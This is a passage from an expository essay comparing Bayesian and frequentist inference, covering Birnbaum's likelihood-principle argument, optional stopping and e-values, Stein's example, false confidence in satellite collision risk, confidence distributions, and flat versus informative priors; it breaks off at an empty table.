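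To apply his argument to the coin, suppose the researcher draws a card to choose between the two plans, with equal chances. The probability of drawing the 12-toss plan and then getting 9 heads and 3 tails is 110 θ⁹(1−θ)³. For the third-tail plan it is 27.5 θ⁹(1−θ)³. Given that one of these happened, the probability that she followed the 12-toss plan is 80%, whatever θ is. We therefore learn nothing more about θ by finding out which plan she followed, so by sufficiency the two results are equally good evidence. By conditionality, each is also as good as the same result obtained without drawing a card. So 9 heads and 3 tails must be equally good evidence under both plans.

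In *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, Mayo (2014) objects that the argument changes the meaning of an inference halfway through. A frequentist can treat the two card results alike by ignoring the card and averaging the p-values, which gives 0.053 for both. But under conditionality, she should report only the p-value for the plan she followed, either 0.073 or 0.033. Mayo concludes that Birnbaum's argument either relies on contradictory instructions or assumes what it is meant to prove.

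Peña and Berger reply that Mayo has changed the sufficiency principle. Her version applies to the output of a statistical method, such as the averaged p-value. Theirs applies to the researcher's final conclusion and does not require averaging. A researcher who reports 0.073 after one card and 0.033 after the other has drawn different conclusions from results that the principle treats as equal, so she has already rejected the principle, which is a premise of the argument.

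On that reading the theorem is correct. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, proved a version for finite experiments and verified it with the proof checker Lean. Their analysis shows that the result depends heavily on representing evidence by a single function, which allows equalities to be linked in a chain. Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, had argued that the theorem needs a hypothesis Birnbaum did not state. Peña and Berger consider the chain harmless because they think anyone who accepts each equality should accept the conclusion.

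Frequentists can therefore keep their p-values by restricting sufficiency, conditionality or the way the two are combined. They can also accept the theorem but deny that it settles which methods to use. In *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, Gandenberger offers a proof designed to avoid two standard replies to Birnbaum's, but he warns against treating such proofs as arguments against frequentist methods. A frequentist may think that two results are equally good evidence and still care more about how often a method leads to wrong conclusions.

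Birnbaum himself rejected the principle within a decade. According to Mayo's *Rejoinder* (2014), he thought it allowed interpretations that "can be seriously misleading with high probability". One of his examples was a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks good.

### Looking until the result is significant

Suppose the researchers testing the blood pressure tablet calculate a two-sided p-value after each new participant and stop when it falls below 0.05. Even if the tablet does nothing, this will eventually happen with probability 1. Mayo considers such a study that stops after 169 observations. If the tablet study stopped at that point, the average reduction would be about 1.5 points.

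With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval excludes zero at the same moment. So if the tablet does nothing, a Bayesian who follows this rule is certain to end up with an interval that excludes the true value. David Cox thought such examples refuted the likelihood principle. Berger, Wolpert and colleagues (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, blame the p-value instead.

A Bayesian who puts half her prior probability on zero effect is harder to mislead, because of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. With the same prior as before, her Bayes factor after 169 people is 1.9 in favour of *no* effect.

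Companies use A/B tests to compare two versions of a product, such as an app's current design (A) and a new one (B), and their staff often watch the results as they arrive. In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026) measured how often different rules give false positives, which means declaring B better when there is no difference. They simulated 10,000 tests for each rule and checked the data after every 50 people per group, up to 5,000 per group, for a maximum of 100 looks per test.

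| Rule for declaring B better | False positives | Average people per group at stopping, if B is better by 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided p-value below 0.05 | 30.3% | 185 |
| Posterior probability above 95%, flat prior | 30.3% | 185 |
| Bayes factor above 20, prior standard deviation 0.2 | 1.9% | 502 |
| Bayes factor above 20, prior standard deviation 0.4 | 1.6% | 525 |

The first two rows are identical because the one-sided match under a flat prior holds at every look, so the two rules stop at the same moment on the same data. Using a posterior here does not reduce the false positives. Schultzberg and Frånberg note that several commercial platforms offer flat or nearly flat priors by default.

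The numerical agreement therefore holds under optional stopping only if the frequentist ignores the extra looks at the data. To get a 5% error rate, she has to use a stricter threshold, as the vaccine trial's statisticians did. The Bayesian can keep her 95%, but she can't call the remaining 5% an error rate.

Stopping on a large Bayes factor keeps false positives rare, but it takes nearly three times as many people here. Frequentist designs with a planned schedule can be more sensitive. In another simulation, with at most 1,000 people per group, a frequentist design with 14 scheduled looks at the data detected the same effect 99.6% of the time, compared with 94.1% for a Bayes factor rule that checked after every pair of people. The frequentist design also had more false positives (5.1% compared with 1.1%), so part of its greater sensitivity came from a looser standard. The advantage of the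 Bayes factor rule is that researchers don't have to fix a maximum sample size in advance.

### Ville's inequality and e-values

The Bayes factor rule has a low false-positive rate because of a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 in a critique of von Mises's kollektivs. The theorem is easiest to understand as a limit on what a gambler can win from fair bets.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that a coin is biased. She has a flat prior on θ, and at each toss she divides all her money between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities she gives them. The casino pays even odds, which are fair if the coin is fair. At first she thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so she bets 50 cents on each and has $1 after either outcome. If the first toss is heads, she raises her probability of heads to 2/3 and bets 2/3 of her money on heads and 1/3 on tails. She will then have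 $1.33 after another head or $0.67 after a tail. If the coin is fair, these outcomes are equally likely, so she will have $1 on average.

After 9 heads and 3 tails, in any order, she has $1.43. This is exactly the Bayes factor in favour of a biased coin, and it is the same whether she planned 12 tosses or was waiting for the third tail. The evidence for bias is weak. If she began with even odds that the coin was fair, she would still give a fair coin a probability of 41%.

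Could she reach $20 just by playing long enough? If the coin is fair, her average fortune stays at $1 however she decides when to stop. Suppose she had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. By stopping there, she could bring her average above 5% of $20, which is $1. That is impossible, because she can never have less than nothing to offset those wins. The same argument works for any threshold. If Bₙ is the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis H₀ after n observations, *Ville's inequality* is

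P(Bₙ ≥ 1/α for some n | H₀) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the researcher checks it after every observation and sets no maximum sample size. In the A/B tests the limit was 2.5%, because a difference in either direction can raise the Bayes factor but only a result in favour of B counted as a false positive.

The argument needs a proper prior, meaning one with a finite total, because the gambler starts with a fixed sum and divides it. This rules out a flat prior on an unbounded range. Any proper prior preserves the guarantee, even one that nobody believes, though a badly chosen one makes real effects slower to detect. When Schultzberg and Frånberg tried prior standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.4, the false-positive rate stayed between 1.6% and 1.9%.

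Statisticians now use the same idea without necessarily starting from a prior. An *e-value* is the observed value of a quantity that cannot be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. By the gambler's argument, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 5% under the null hypothesis. If the average is at most 1 at every possible stopping time, this 5% limit holds whenever the researcher decides to stop.

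For a point null, the agreement survives optional stopping when the shared number is a Bayes factor with a proper prior rather than a tail probability. The mixture sequential probability ratio test, a widely used frequentist method, calculates exactly the same number. Its users choose a "mixing distribution" where a Bayesian would choose a prior. Bayesians use the result to update their prior odds, while frequentists use it to limit how often they reject a true hypothesis.

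Researchers can also turn Bayes factors into intervals by testing every possible effect and keeping those whose Bayes factor has not reached 20. These intervals, called a *confidence sequence*, have at least a 95% chance of all containing the true effect, however often the researchers look. They are wider than ordinary intervals. For the tablet trial with 100 people, the interval runs from −1.3 to 5.2 points if the prior has a standard deviation of 10 points around each tested effect, while the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 3.9.

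### Do posteriors stay calibrated?

Many Bayesians think that optional stopping needs no correction. In his 2017 blog post *Continuous Learning from Data*, the biostatistician Frank Harrell quotes Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1963 that it was entirely appropriate to collect data "until a point has been proven or disproven". In *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, Harrell argues that the type I error rate is the wrong probability to use. It is the chance of a positive result when the treatment does nothing, whereas he wants the chance that the treatment does nothing when the result is positive.

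In his simulations, Harrell draws a different true effect for each trial from a prior. He then selects the trials that led to a particular decision and counts how often that decision was correct. If the analysis uses the same prior, decisions made at a posterior probability of 95% are correct 95% of the time, whatever the stopping rule.

Von Mises's urns show why the agreement survives. Of 1,000 urns, 250 are rich, with 80% white balls, and 750 are poor, with 40%. Suppose a statistician draws from each urn, replacing the ball each time, and stops when the posterior probability that the urn is rich passes 90%. Five white balls at the start are enough. About 82 of the rich urns and 8 of the poor ones will begin that way, so 91% of the urns with this record are rich, which equals the posterior probability. The counts would be the same if she had planned to draw five balls from every urn. The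 stopping rule determines which urns she keeps drawing from, but it doesn't change the share of rich urns among those with the same record.

This is a good reply if the prior describes the real mix of effects. If it does not, looking more often can make the errors much worse. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes to its app, of which 700 do nothing and 300 have the effect of 0.2 standard deviations in the table. With a flat prior and a single look at 5,000 people per group, about 35 of the useless changes and virtually all the useful ones would pass the 95% threshold. About 90% of the declared winners would then be real. With 100 looks, about 212 useless changes would pass, and 59% of the winners would be real.

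The Bayes factor rule with a prior standard deviation of 0.2 would select only about 13 useless changes, so about 96% of its winners would be real. Ville's inequality limits the chance that a useless change wins, even if the Bayesian's prior is wrong, but it doesn't give the probability that any one winner is real.

### Which trials does the prior describe?

In *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, Kristensen and Parner (2025) accept that posteriors are calibrated but ask which imagined trials they are calibrated to. In their example, investigator A always collects ten measurements, while investigator B stops after five if their average is above 1. In a simulated study with a true mean of 2, the first five measurements averaged 0.77, so B continued, and both investigators ended with the same ten measurements, averaging 0.88.

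| Analysis | Estimate by A | Estimate by B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist, with B correcting for the chance to stop | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Bayesian, if the threshold is unrelated to the true mean | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Bayesian, if the threshold depends on the true mean | 0.89 | 1.62 |

The frequentist B raises her estimate because studies that continue are those whose first five measurements happened to be low. A Bayesian usually makes no such correction, because the decision to continue depends only on measurements that both investigators have, so it leaves the likelihood unchanged apart from a constant factor. A Bayesian would have to make an allowance if, for example, an investigator collected all the data and then discarded everything after the point where the running average was highest, because her choice would depend on measurements she did not report.

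The last row of the table comes from a different assumption about how people design trials. Stephen Senn had asked why two Bayesians with the same beliefs would choose different designs. Kristensen and Parner suggest that a designer may know something about the treatment and set a higher threshold for a better one. In their model, the threshold is usually about half a point below the true mean. Since B continued after an average of 0.77, her threshold must have been at least that high, which suggests a true mean above about 1.3. A would have continued regardless, so she learns nothing from having done so.

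A prior can therefore describe trials that all use the same threshold, or trials in which the threshold varies with the effect. Each investigator's posterior is calibrated to her own set of trials, but the two posteriors may differ. Kristensen and Parner conclude that interim looks don't affect Bayesian answers only under a particular choice of prior, and contrast this with Harrell's view.

They are right that a design can contain information about the effect. But their calculation for B averages over possible thresholds, even though B set her threshold at 1 and knew it. If B uses the known threshold in the same model, her estimate becomes about 1.48, and so does A's if A also knows the threshold. Once A and B know both the threshold and the first five measurements, the decision to continue adds no information. The extra information in this example comes from the choice of threshold, and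 a Bayesian who accounts for that choice can still ignore the stopping decision itself.

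## If the numbers are equal, what can one reading do that the other cannot?

When the doctor uses a flat prior for the woman whose blood pressure measured 145 and then 135, both methods give a 95% interval of 131.7 to 148.3. The posterior probability that her usual blood pressure is at most 135 and the p-value for that hypothesis are both 12%. But only the Bayesian 12% is a probability about the woman, so the doctor can combine it with other beliefs and use it to weigh the consequences of a decision. The doctor can also use the posterior to find the probability of anything else that depends on the woman's blood pressure.

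### A decision with costs

Suppose a treatment helps only people whose usual blood pressure is above 135. Treating someone who doesn't need it does $1,000 worth of harm, and failing to treat someone who does need it costs $300. The doctor's expected costs are

treat: 0.12 × $1,000 = $120
don't treat: 0.88 × $300 = $264

She should therefore treat the woman, as she would whenever the probability that the treatment is unnecessary is below 300/1,300, or 23%. If she also thinks there is a 60% chance that the woman would take the tablets, whatever her blood pressure, the probability that the woman needs the tablets and would take them is 0.88 × 0.60 = 53%.

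The p-value cannot replace the 0.12 in these calculations, because multiplying the probability of certain readings by $1,000 does not give an expected cost.

Frequentists can make decisions in other ways. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist probability and frequentist statistics*, used the term "inductive behavior" for adjusting our actions to observations, and looked for rules that succeed as often as possible. One such rule is to treat the confidence interval as a list of all plausible values and choose the action with the lowest worst-case cost. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) calls this kind of approach obvious but rarely applied. The woman's interval includes values on both sides of 135, so treating her could cost as much as $1,000, and not treating her could cost as much as $300. By this rule, the doctor should not treat her, which is the opposite of the Bayesian decision even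 though both methods gave the same interval.

If the interval has 95% coverage, the worst-case rule guarantees that the actual loss will exceed the calculated worst case in at most 5% of repeated uses, as *Certified Decisions* (2025) explains. For example, when a patient's whole interval is above 135, the doctor treats the patient and calculates a worst-case loss of zero. Patients who don't need treatment will get such an interval at most 2.5% of the time. *Certified Decisions* also proves that every reasonable rule with this kind of guarantee can take the same worst-case form. According to *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025), these rules suit people who are averse to ambiguity. However, the rules ignore how probable the worst case is.

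The expected-cost calculation is only as reliable as the prior. If the doctor uses her original prior, based on an average of 120 for women of this age, the probability that treatment is unnecessary rises from 12% to 24%. That is just above the 23% threshold, so she should not treat the woman after all. The flat prior makes the two intervals equal, but she shouldn't base her decision on it if she has relevant information that it leaves out.

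### Stein's hundred means

A posterior for a parameter gives a posterior for any function of it. A confidence interval for the parameter can also be converted into one for the function if the function only rises or only falls. In the vaccine trial, for example, converting the limits for the vaccine group's share of cases gave the limits for efficacy. In 1959 the American statistician Charles Stein showed what can go wrong with other functions.

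Suppose researchers measure 100 unknown means once each, with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and use a flat prior for every mean. For a measurement xᵢ of the mean θᵢ, the 95% credible interval is xᵢ ± 1.96, the same as the 95% confidence interval. Now suppose they want to estimate the sum of the squared means, ψ = Σθᵢ², and all the true means are zero, so ψ is zero too.

The posterior for θᵢ is normal around xᵢ with a variance of 1, so the expected value of θᵢ² is xᵢ² + 1. Adding these up gives

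posterior mean of ψ = Σxᵢ² + 100
posterior variance of ψ = 4Σxᵢ² + 200

The measurements are pure noise, and their squares add up to about 100. The posterior mean is therefore about 200, with a standard deviation of about 25. A 95% credible interval runs from roughly 155 to 250, although the true value is zero.

The error arises because squaring turns negative errors into positive ones. On average, xᵢ² exceeds θᵢ² by 1, so a good estimate would subtract 1 for each mean. The posterior adds 1 instead, which makes it too high by 2 per mean, or 200 in total. With a single mean, an error of 2 is slightly less than a typical posterior standard deviation. With 100 means, the error is a hundred times larger but the standard deviation is only ten times larger, so the posterior is centred about eight standard deviations from the truth.

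We can also trace the problem to the prior. A prior that is flat for each mean is not flat for ψ, because in 100 dimensions there is much more volume far from zero than near it. The implied prior density for ψ is proportional to ψ⁴⁹, so it is more than 500 trillion times as high at ψ = 200 as at ψ = 100.

A frequentist can avoid this by working with Σxᵢ² directly, since its distribution depends only on ψ. If the squares add up to 100, the 95% upper limit for ψ is about 28.

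Hjort and Schweder (2017), in *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes*, call this the length problem and note that it also affects Fisher's fiducial argument. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution*, simulated 80% intervals for √ψ with 100 means. A reference prior, which is a default prior designed for the parameter of interest, did better than the flat prior, but its coverage still fell below 80% when √ψ was small.

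A Bayesian can reply that nobody who expected the means to be near zero would use these priors. If the true means were far from zero, the flat priors would do much less harm. With every mean equal to 10, for example, the 95% credible interval for ψ would have about 83% coverage. The reply is a good defence of Bayesian reasoning, but not of the habit of using flat priors because they give familiar intervals. The researchers could find that all 100 intervals match the frequentist ones perfectly and still get a badly wrong answer for ψ.

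Plante (1984), in *A reexamination of stein's antifiducial example*, found that when a problem involves enough means, the same set of values can belong to one procedure with almost no coverage and to another with almost complete coverage. This is a complication for frequentists too, because a procedure's poor coverage doesn't settle how far to trust the particular set of values it gave.

### Satellites and the false confidence theorem

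Two dimensions are enough to cause problems in practice. Satellite operators estimate how close two satellites will pass and move one of them if the risk of a collision is too high. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (2017; journal version 2019), Balch, Martin and Ferson studied how operators calculate this risk.

Let R be the combined radius of the two satellites and S the standard deviation of the error in each direction. With flat priors, the probability of a collision is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit. It is then

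1 − exp(−R² / (2S²))

If S is ten times R, this is only 0.5%. The operator will therefore be at least 99.5% sure that the satellites will miss each other, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues say that larger errors are normal, because satellites are metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres. Once the errors are large, worse data lower the calculated risk, because the possible positions spread over a larger area while the target stays the same size. Engineers call this probability dilution.

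A NASA group treats a collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would catch 91% of head-on collisions when S is ten times R, 65% when S is twenty times R, and none when S is more than about 34 times R.

As with the wells, the operator can ask about rows or columns. A row contains only encounters that will end in a collision, and the frequentist asks what fraction of them the operator would catch. A column contains only encounters with the same tracking data, and the Bayesian asks what fraction of them will end in a collision. If satellites' true separations are spread evenly over a wide area, as the flat prior assumes, the right answer to the Bayesian question is 0.5%.

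Even a low probability of collision can justify moving a satellite. Suppose a collision would cost $500 million and moving the satellite costs $10,000. At a probability of 0.5%, the expected loss is about $2.5 million, so the operator should move it. But if S is 200 times R, the expected loss never exceeds $6,250, which is less than the cost of moving, so moving is never worthwhile. Never moving is reasonable if the prior is right, because almost all the alarms would be false, but if the prior is wrong, the operator could ignore a serious danger.

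Balch and colleagues proved that something similar happens with almost any posterior. Their *false confidence theorem* applies when the posterior density has a finite maximum. For any true parameter value θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set of values A that does not contain θ and for which

P(posterior probability of A ≥ 1 − α | θ) ≥ p

In other words, there is always some false claim that the posterior will almost certainly make look almost certain.

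Because the posterior density has a finite height, a narrow enough interval around the true value must have a very low posterior probability. The claim that the parameter lies outside that interval is false but gets all the remaining probability. For instance, if the woman's usual blood pressure is exactly 140, the claim that it is not between 139.9 and 140.1 is false. With a flat prior, the doctor will give this claim a probability of at least 98%, whatever the two readings are.

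Balch and colleagues go too far when they conclude that on this question "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong." The doctor is not misled in any harmful way, since the maximum probability she would give any other interval of that width is just as low or lower. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016), which also presents the theorem, accepts that the mere existence of such claims may not be a serious concern. It becomes serious when people act on one of them, as satellite operators do when they accept that two satellites will miss.

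### Confidence distributions

A posterior contains much more than one interval. Some frequentists have tried to match it with a *confidence distribution*, which combines the confidence limits for every level into one curve. Its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, for example, are the limits of a 95% confidence interval. For the woman's blood pressure, it is the same curve as Fisher's fiducial distribution and the posterior from a flat prior. If C(θ) is the confidence that the parameter is at most θ, and θ₀ is the true value, the defining condition is

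P(C(θ₀) ≤ u | θ₀) = u for every u between 0 and 1

Two Norwegian statisticians, Tore Schweder and Nils Lid Hjort, have done much to develop the idea. *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, which they wrote in 2002 and posted online in 2026, uses "probability" only for repeated sampling and "confidence" for statements about parameters, so the ordinary rules of probability do not always apply to confidence.

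| Task | Posterior | Confidence distribution |
|---|---|---|
| State an interval at any level | Yes | Yes, and it has the stated coverage |
| Convert to a function that only rises or only falls | Yes | Yes |
| Combine independent studies | Yes, by Bayes' theorem | Yes, after converting each distribution into a likelihood |
| Convert to any other function, or combine several parameters | Yes | Usually not, so the researcher must build a new one from the data |
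| Average costs over the distribution | Gives the expected cost | Gives a number with no general guarantee |

To convert a confidence distribution into a likelihood, researchers need to know how it was built. Hjort and Schweder combined six studies of lidocaine, a drug given to heart attack patients, and estimated that it multiplied the risk of death by 1.73 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 3.03). They got an almost identical combined curve when they used only the six studies' confidence curves instead of the original counts.

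The ban on ordinary conversions protects a frequentist from Stein's mistake. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, applied the method to a simplified version of the satellite problem. They built a distribution directly from the observed distance between the satellites, rather than converting one for the satellites' positions. In their example, the satellites collide if they come within 2 units of each other. The true distance is 1.99, the observed distance is 5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2.5.

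| Method | 90% interval for the distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior from flat priors | 2.01 to 9.57 | just under 5% probability |
| Confidence distribution | 0 to 8.63 | 22% confidence |

In repeated simulations with the same true distance, the confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only about 5% of the time, however noisy the data were. The posterior gave a miss more than 95% probability more often as the noise increased.

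Cunen and colleagues concluded that confidence distributions are free of false confidence. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) replied in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that this is true only of one-sided claims, such as that the distance is more than 2. They considered the claim that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. If the distance is 2, this claim is false, but the confidence distribution tends to give it high confidence.

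Lee and Lee defended confidence distributions by pointing out that the one for the distance between the satellites can put positive confidence on exactly zero, which violates the theorem's condition of a finite density. That rules out false confidence if the true distance is zero. For other distances, they accept that some false claims still get high confidence, but argue that operators care only about whether the satellites will collide. This seems right for satellites, but it means that researchers cannot use a confidence distribution to answer every question about a parameter, the way a Bayesian can use a posterior.

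Martin and colleagues would rather give up the rule that the belief in a claim and in its opposite must add up to 100%. In the table's example, their method gives 56% belief to a miss and none to a collision, and leaves the other 44% uncommitted. This avoids false confidence but makes decisions harder, because the operator can calculate only a range for the expected cost. Lee and Lee object that the method often gives zero belief to a short interval that contains the true value.

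### Are the two results ever the same?

In *Bayesian and frequentist results are not the same, ever*, the computer scientist Allen Downey argues that comparing Bayesian and frequentist results makes no more sense than comparing a second with a metre. A Bayesian result is a posterior distribution, while a frequentist result is an estimate, an interval or a p-value. Bayesians can reduce the posterior to an interval, but he thinks this throws away what makes the posterior useful.

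He gives the example of a doctor choosing between two drugs that appear to be 90% and 95% effective, with a p-value of 0.04 for the difference. The p-value doesn't take into account that one drug may cost more or have worse side effects, or that if she always prescribes the second drug, she will never find out whether the first is better. With a posterior, she can maximize the expected benefit. She can also prescribe each drug with a probability equal to its posterior probability of being the better one, a method called Thompson sampling. With a flat prior on the difference, she would give the second drug to about 98% of patients and keep learning about the first from the rest.

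The blog post *Can you have confidence in a confidence interval?* concludes that people can usually treat a confidence interval as a credible interval, because a Bayesian analysis would have given almost the same result. In its example, 127 of 400 artists are left-handed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 27.2% to 36.3%. With a flat prior, the posterior probability of that interval is also about 95%. (The post gives 94%, but it counts ten right-handed artists too few.) Mayo, in *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"* (2012), objects to the common claim that both schools reach the same conclusions, because that claim makes the choice between them look like a matter of taste.

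Downey overstates his case. The limits of a confidence interval and a credible interval are in the same units, and researchers can learn something by comparing them. Frequentists can also report a whole distribution. But he is right that the results support different next steps. The example of the artists doesn't show otherwise, because it ends with the interval, before any next step is taken.

Equal numbers sometimes lead to equal decisions. Suppose each extra patient cured is worth $10,000 and Downey's second drug costs $400 more per patient. A Bayesian with a flat prior expects the second drug to cure five more patients per 100, a benefit worth $500 per patient, and so prescribes it. A frequentist who simply uses the estimated difference of five percentage points makes the same choice. They agree because the benefit is proportional to the difference, so only the average of the posterior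 matters.

In the blood pressure example, the costs jumped at 135, and the Bayesian and the frequentist made opposite decisions from the same interval. The frequentist could have made the same decision as the Bayesian, and could even defend the expected-cost rule by its results over many patients. But the interval's 95% coverage was not a reason to use that rule instead of the worst-case one.

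## Is the prior that makes the numbers agree believable?

In the tablet trial, the Bayesian's interval and one-sided probability equal the frequentist's if her prior is flat. That prior is hard to believe because it makes an 800-point fall in blood pressure as plausible as a 2-point fall, although nobody's blood pressure is anywhere near 800.

If she spreads her belief evenly over all effects from −1,000 to 1,000 points, then effects of at most 10 points in either direction, the only ones the researchers seriously expect, have a probability of 1%. If she widens the range to a million points each way, they have a probability of 0.001%. A flat prior on the whole number line is the limit as the range grows, so any finite range of effects has negligible weight compared with the larger effects outside it.

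The problem is milder when the parameter has natural limits, but it remains. A treatment can change the risk of death by at most 100 percentage points, and *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) treats changes of up to 15 points as typical. A Bayesian who uses a flat prior for the risk in each group gives such changes a probability of only 28%, and gives changes of more than 50 points a probability of 25%.

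A flat prior can also stop people from learning. Suppose a database of a million patients shows lower blood pressure among those who take the tablet. These patients may also differ from others in diet or income, so the database measures the tablet's effect plus an unknown bias. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) proves that if the priors for the effect and the bias are both flat, the posterior for the effect is the same as from the experiment alone. The database adds no information about the effect, because a suitable bias could explain any figure in it. If the Bayesian instead expected a bias of around 1 point in either direction (a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 point), she would learn about as much from the database as from the trial.

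Harrell (2024), in *Traditional Frequentist Inference Uses Unrealistic Priors*, argues that frequentists who get the same numbers implicitly make the same unrealistic assumption. This isn't quite fair, since Neyman's intervals need no prior. The assumption comes in when someone interprets a computed 95% interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true value.

### How much does a narrower prior change?

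Suppose the Bayesian expects small effects and uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ. If the trial's estimate is b, its standard error is s and z = b/s, then

posterior mean = b × τ² / (τ² + s²)

P(effect above zero | data) = Φ(z × τ / √(τ² + s²))

where Φ is again the probability below a given value in a standard normal distribution. Statisticians call this pull towards the centre of the prior *shrinkage*. The table applies the formulas to the tablet, with an estimate of 1.96 points and a standard error of 1.

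| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated reduction | 95% credible interval | Probability that the tablet lowers blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.98 | −0.41 to 2.37 | 91.7% |
| 2 points | 1.57 | −0.19 to 3.32 | 96.0% |
| 4 points | 1.84 | −0.06 to 3.75 | 97.1% |
| Flat | 1.96 | 0 to 3.92 | 97.5% |

With a prior as wide as the standard error, the estimate halves and the probability that the tablet raises blood pressure more than triples, from 2.5% to 8.3%. With a prior four times as wide, the estimate and the probability hardly change. So a Bayesian can get nearly the frequentist's numbers here without believing in effects of 800 points, but she has to think effects of several points are quite likely.

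Schultzberg and Frånberg note that a prior centred on zero also makes false positives rarer. If the researchers declare success whenever the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%, they will declare it for a useless tablet 2.5% of the time under a flat prior but only 0.3% of the time under the narrowest prior in the table. But the narrowest prior also lowers the success rate for a tablet with a true effect of 2 points from 52% to 22%.

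### Greenland and Poole against Gelman

The epidemiologists Greenland and Poole (2013) called flat and nearly flat priors "usually contextually absurd". Their example compared chemotherapy with radiation for glioma, a brain cancer. A prior that is flat on the logarithm of the ratio of death rates makes a thousandfold reduction in deaths, no difference and a thousandfold increase equally credible. They still thought the flat-prior reading of p-values was useful, partly because researchers already read p-values as probabilities, and mostly as the wrong probabilities.

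On this reading, the tablet's two-sided p-value of 0.05 is the probability that the estimate is nearer to zero than to the true effect. Half of it, 2.5%, is the probability that the estimate has the wrong sign. Greenland and Poole used half the p-value as a lower bound on the probability of a wrong sign, relying on Casella and Berger's result for priors that are symmetric around a single peak at zero. Someone who distrusts all detailed priors can therefore still say that the trial doesn't justify more than 97.5% confidence in a benefit.

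The bound depends on where the prior is centred. A doctor who already expected a reduction of about 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1, would be 99.7% sure of a benefit after the trial. For normal priors centred on zero, Greenland and Poole found that the bound is close to the real answer if the prior is more than twice as wide as the standard error, as in the table. Their second defence of the flat-prior result is that it measures the information in the data before anyone adds what they already know.

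In *P values and statistical practice*, Gelman (2015) returned to the reply he had published alongside their article. He accepted the mathematics but thought it could mislead in practice, because he no longer trusted probabilities calculated from weak priors. He thought reasonable statements about how probable an effect is require an informative prior. He also didn't want the prior to put a lump of probability at zero, since true effects in fields such as epidemiology and political science are typically neither exactly zero nor unlimited in size.

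One of his examples of a misleading p-value came from Daryl Bem, a psychologist who reported evidence that people can sense future events. Suppose such an experiment gives a one-sided p-value of 0.01. With a flat prior, a Bayesian becomes 99% sure that the effect is in the predicted direction. With a normal prior centered on zero, whose standard deviation is a tenth of the standard error, she becomes 59% sure. As with the poll of 20 voters, the 1% lower bound is far below the 41% chance she gives to the wrong sign.

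Gelman has the better argument if the aim is a probability someone can act on. Greenland and Poole's bound is still a useful check on overconfidence, as long as people remember it is a bound. *Why I am not a “dualist” in the sense of Sander Greenland* (2013) objects to interpreting the same data both ways, because the two schools have such different aims, and recommends teaching each school with its own experiment. That would keep the two meanings separate, but students would not learn why the numbers so often match.

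Flat priors remain common, even among people who don't believe them. In *The rise and fall of Bayesian statistics* (2025), Gelman admits his own textbooks use them all the time and get results he "wouldn't really believe". He blames what he calls the Bayesian cringe, a feeling that one should apologize for using prior information.

Some investigators plan a trial with an informative prior but analyse it with a flat one. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) calls this a paradox, because the investigator seems to hold two different beliefs. The criticism is right if both priors are beliefs, but an investigator can avoid it by treating the flat-prior analysis as a summary of the data, as Greenland and Poole suggested.

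The US drug regulator, the FDA, describes a prior as information from before the study, not as subjective belief, according to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026). The FDA's draft guidance still requires control of the type I error rate when the prior is noninformative, but not when it is informative. This distinction is sensible because a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior is effectively a frequentist one.

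### Estimating the prior from 23,747 trials

Researchers who want the prior to represent information can try to get it by counting, as with von Mises's urns. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) did this in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, using 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database, the leading collection of systematic reviews in health care. They extracted one estimate and its standard error from each trial, choosing the main outcome where they could.

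Nobody knows the true effect in any of these trials, but we can work out how the true effects are spread. A trial's z-value is the true effect divided by the standard error, called the signal-to-noise ratio, plus random error with a variance of 1. So the variance of the true ratios is the variance of the z-values minus 1. The z-values were described with a mixture of four normal distributions centered on zero, and 1 was subtracted from the variance of each to get the distribution of the true ratios.

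| Share of trials | Standard deviation of z-values | Standard deviation of true ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.19 | 0.64 |
| 31% | 1.71 | 1.38 |
| 30% | 2.40 | 2.18 |
| 7% | 5.65 | 5.56 |

In half of the trials, the true effect is less than 0.84 standard errors from zero. The median trial therefore had only a 13% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, and the average chance was 28%. Researchers usually plan for a chance of 80% or 90%, but they calculate it by assuming the effect they hope to find. A nearly flat prior is wrong as a description of medical trials, because if true effects were spread as widely as it implies, almost every trial would give an overwhelmingly significant result.

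The mixture can serve as a prior for a new trial. The next table gives the results for three z-values, calculated from the mixture.

| z-value | Probability of the right sign, flat prior | Probability of the right sign, past trials | Share of the estimate left after shrinkage | Probability that the usual 95% interval contains the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
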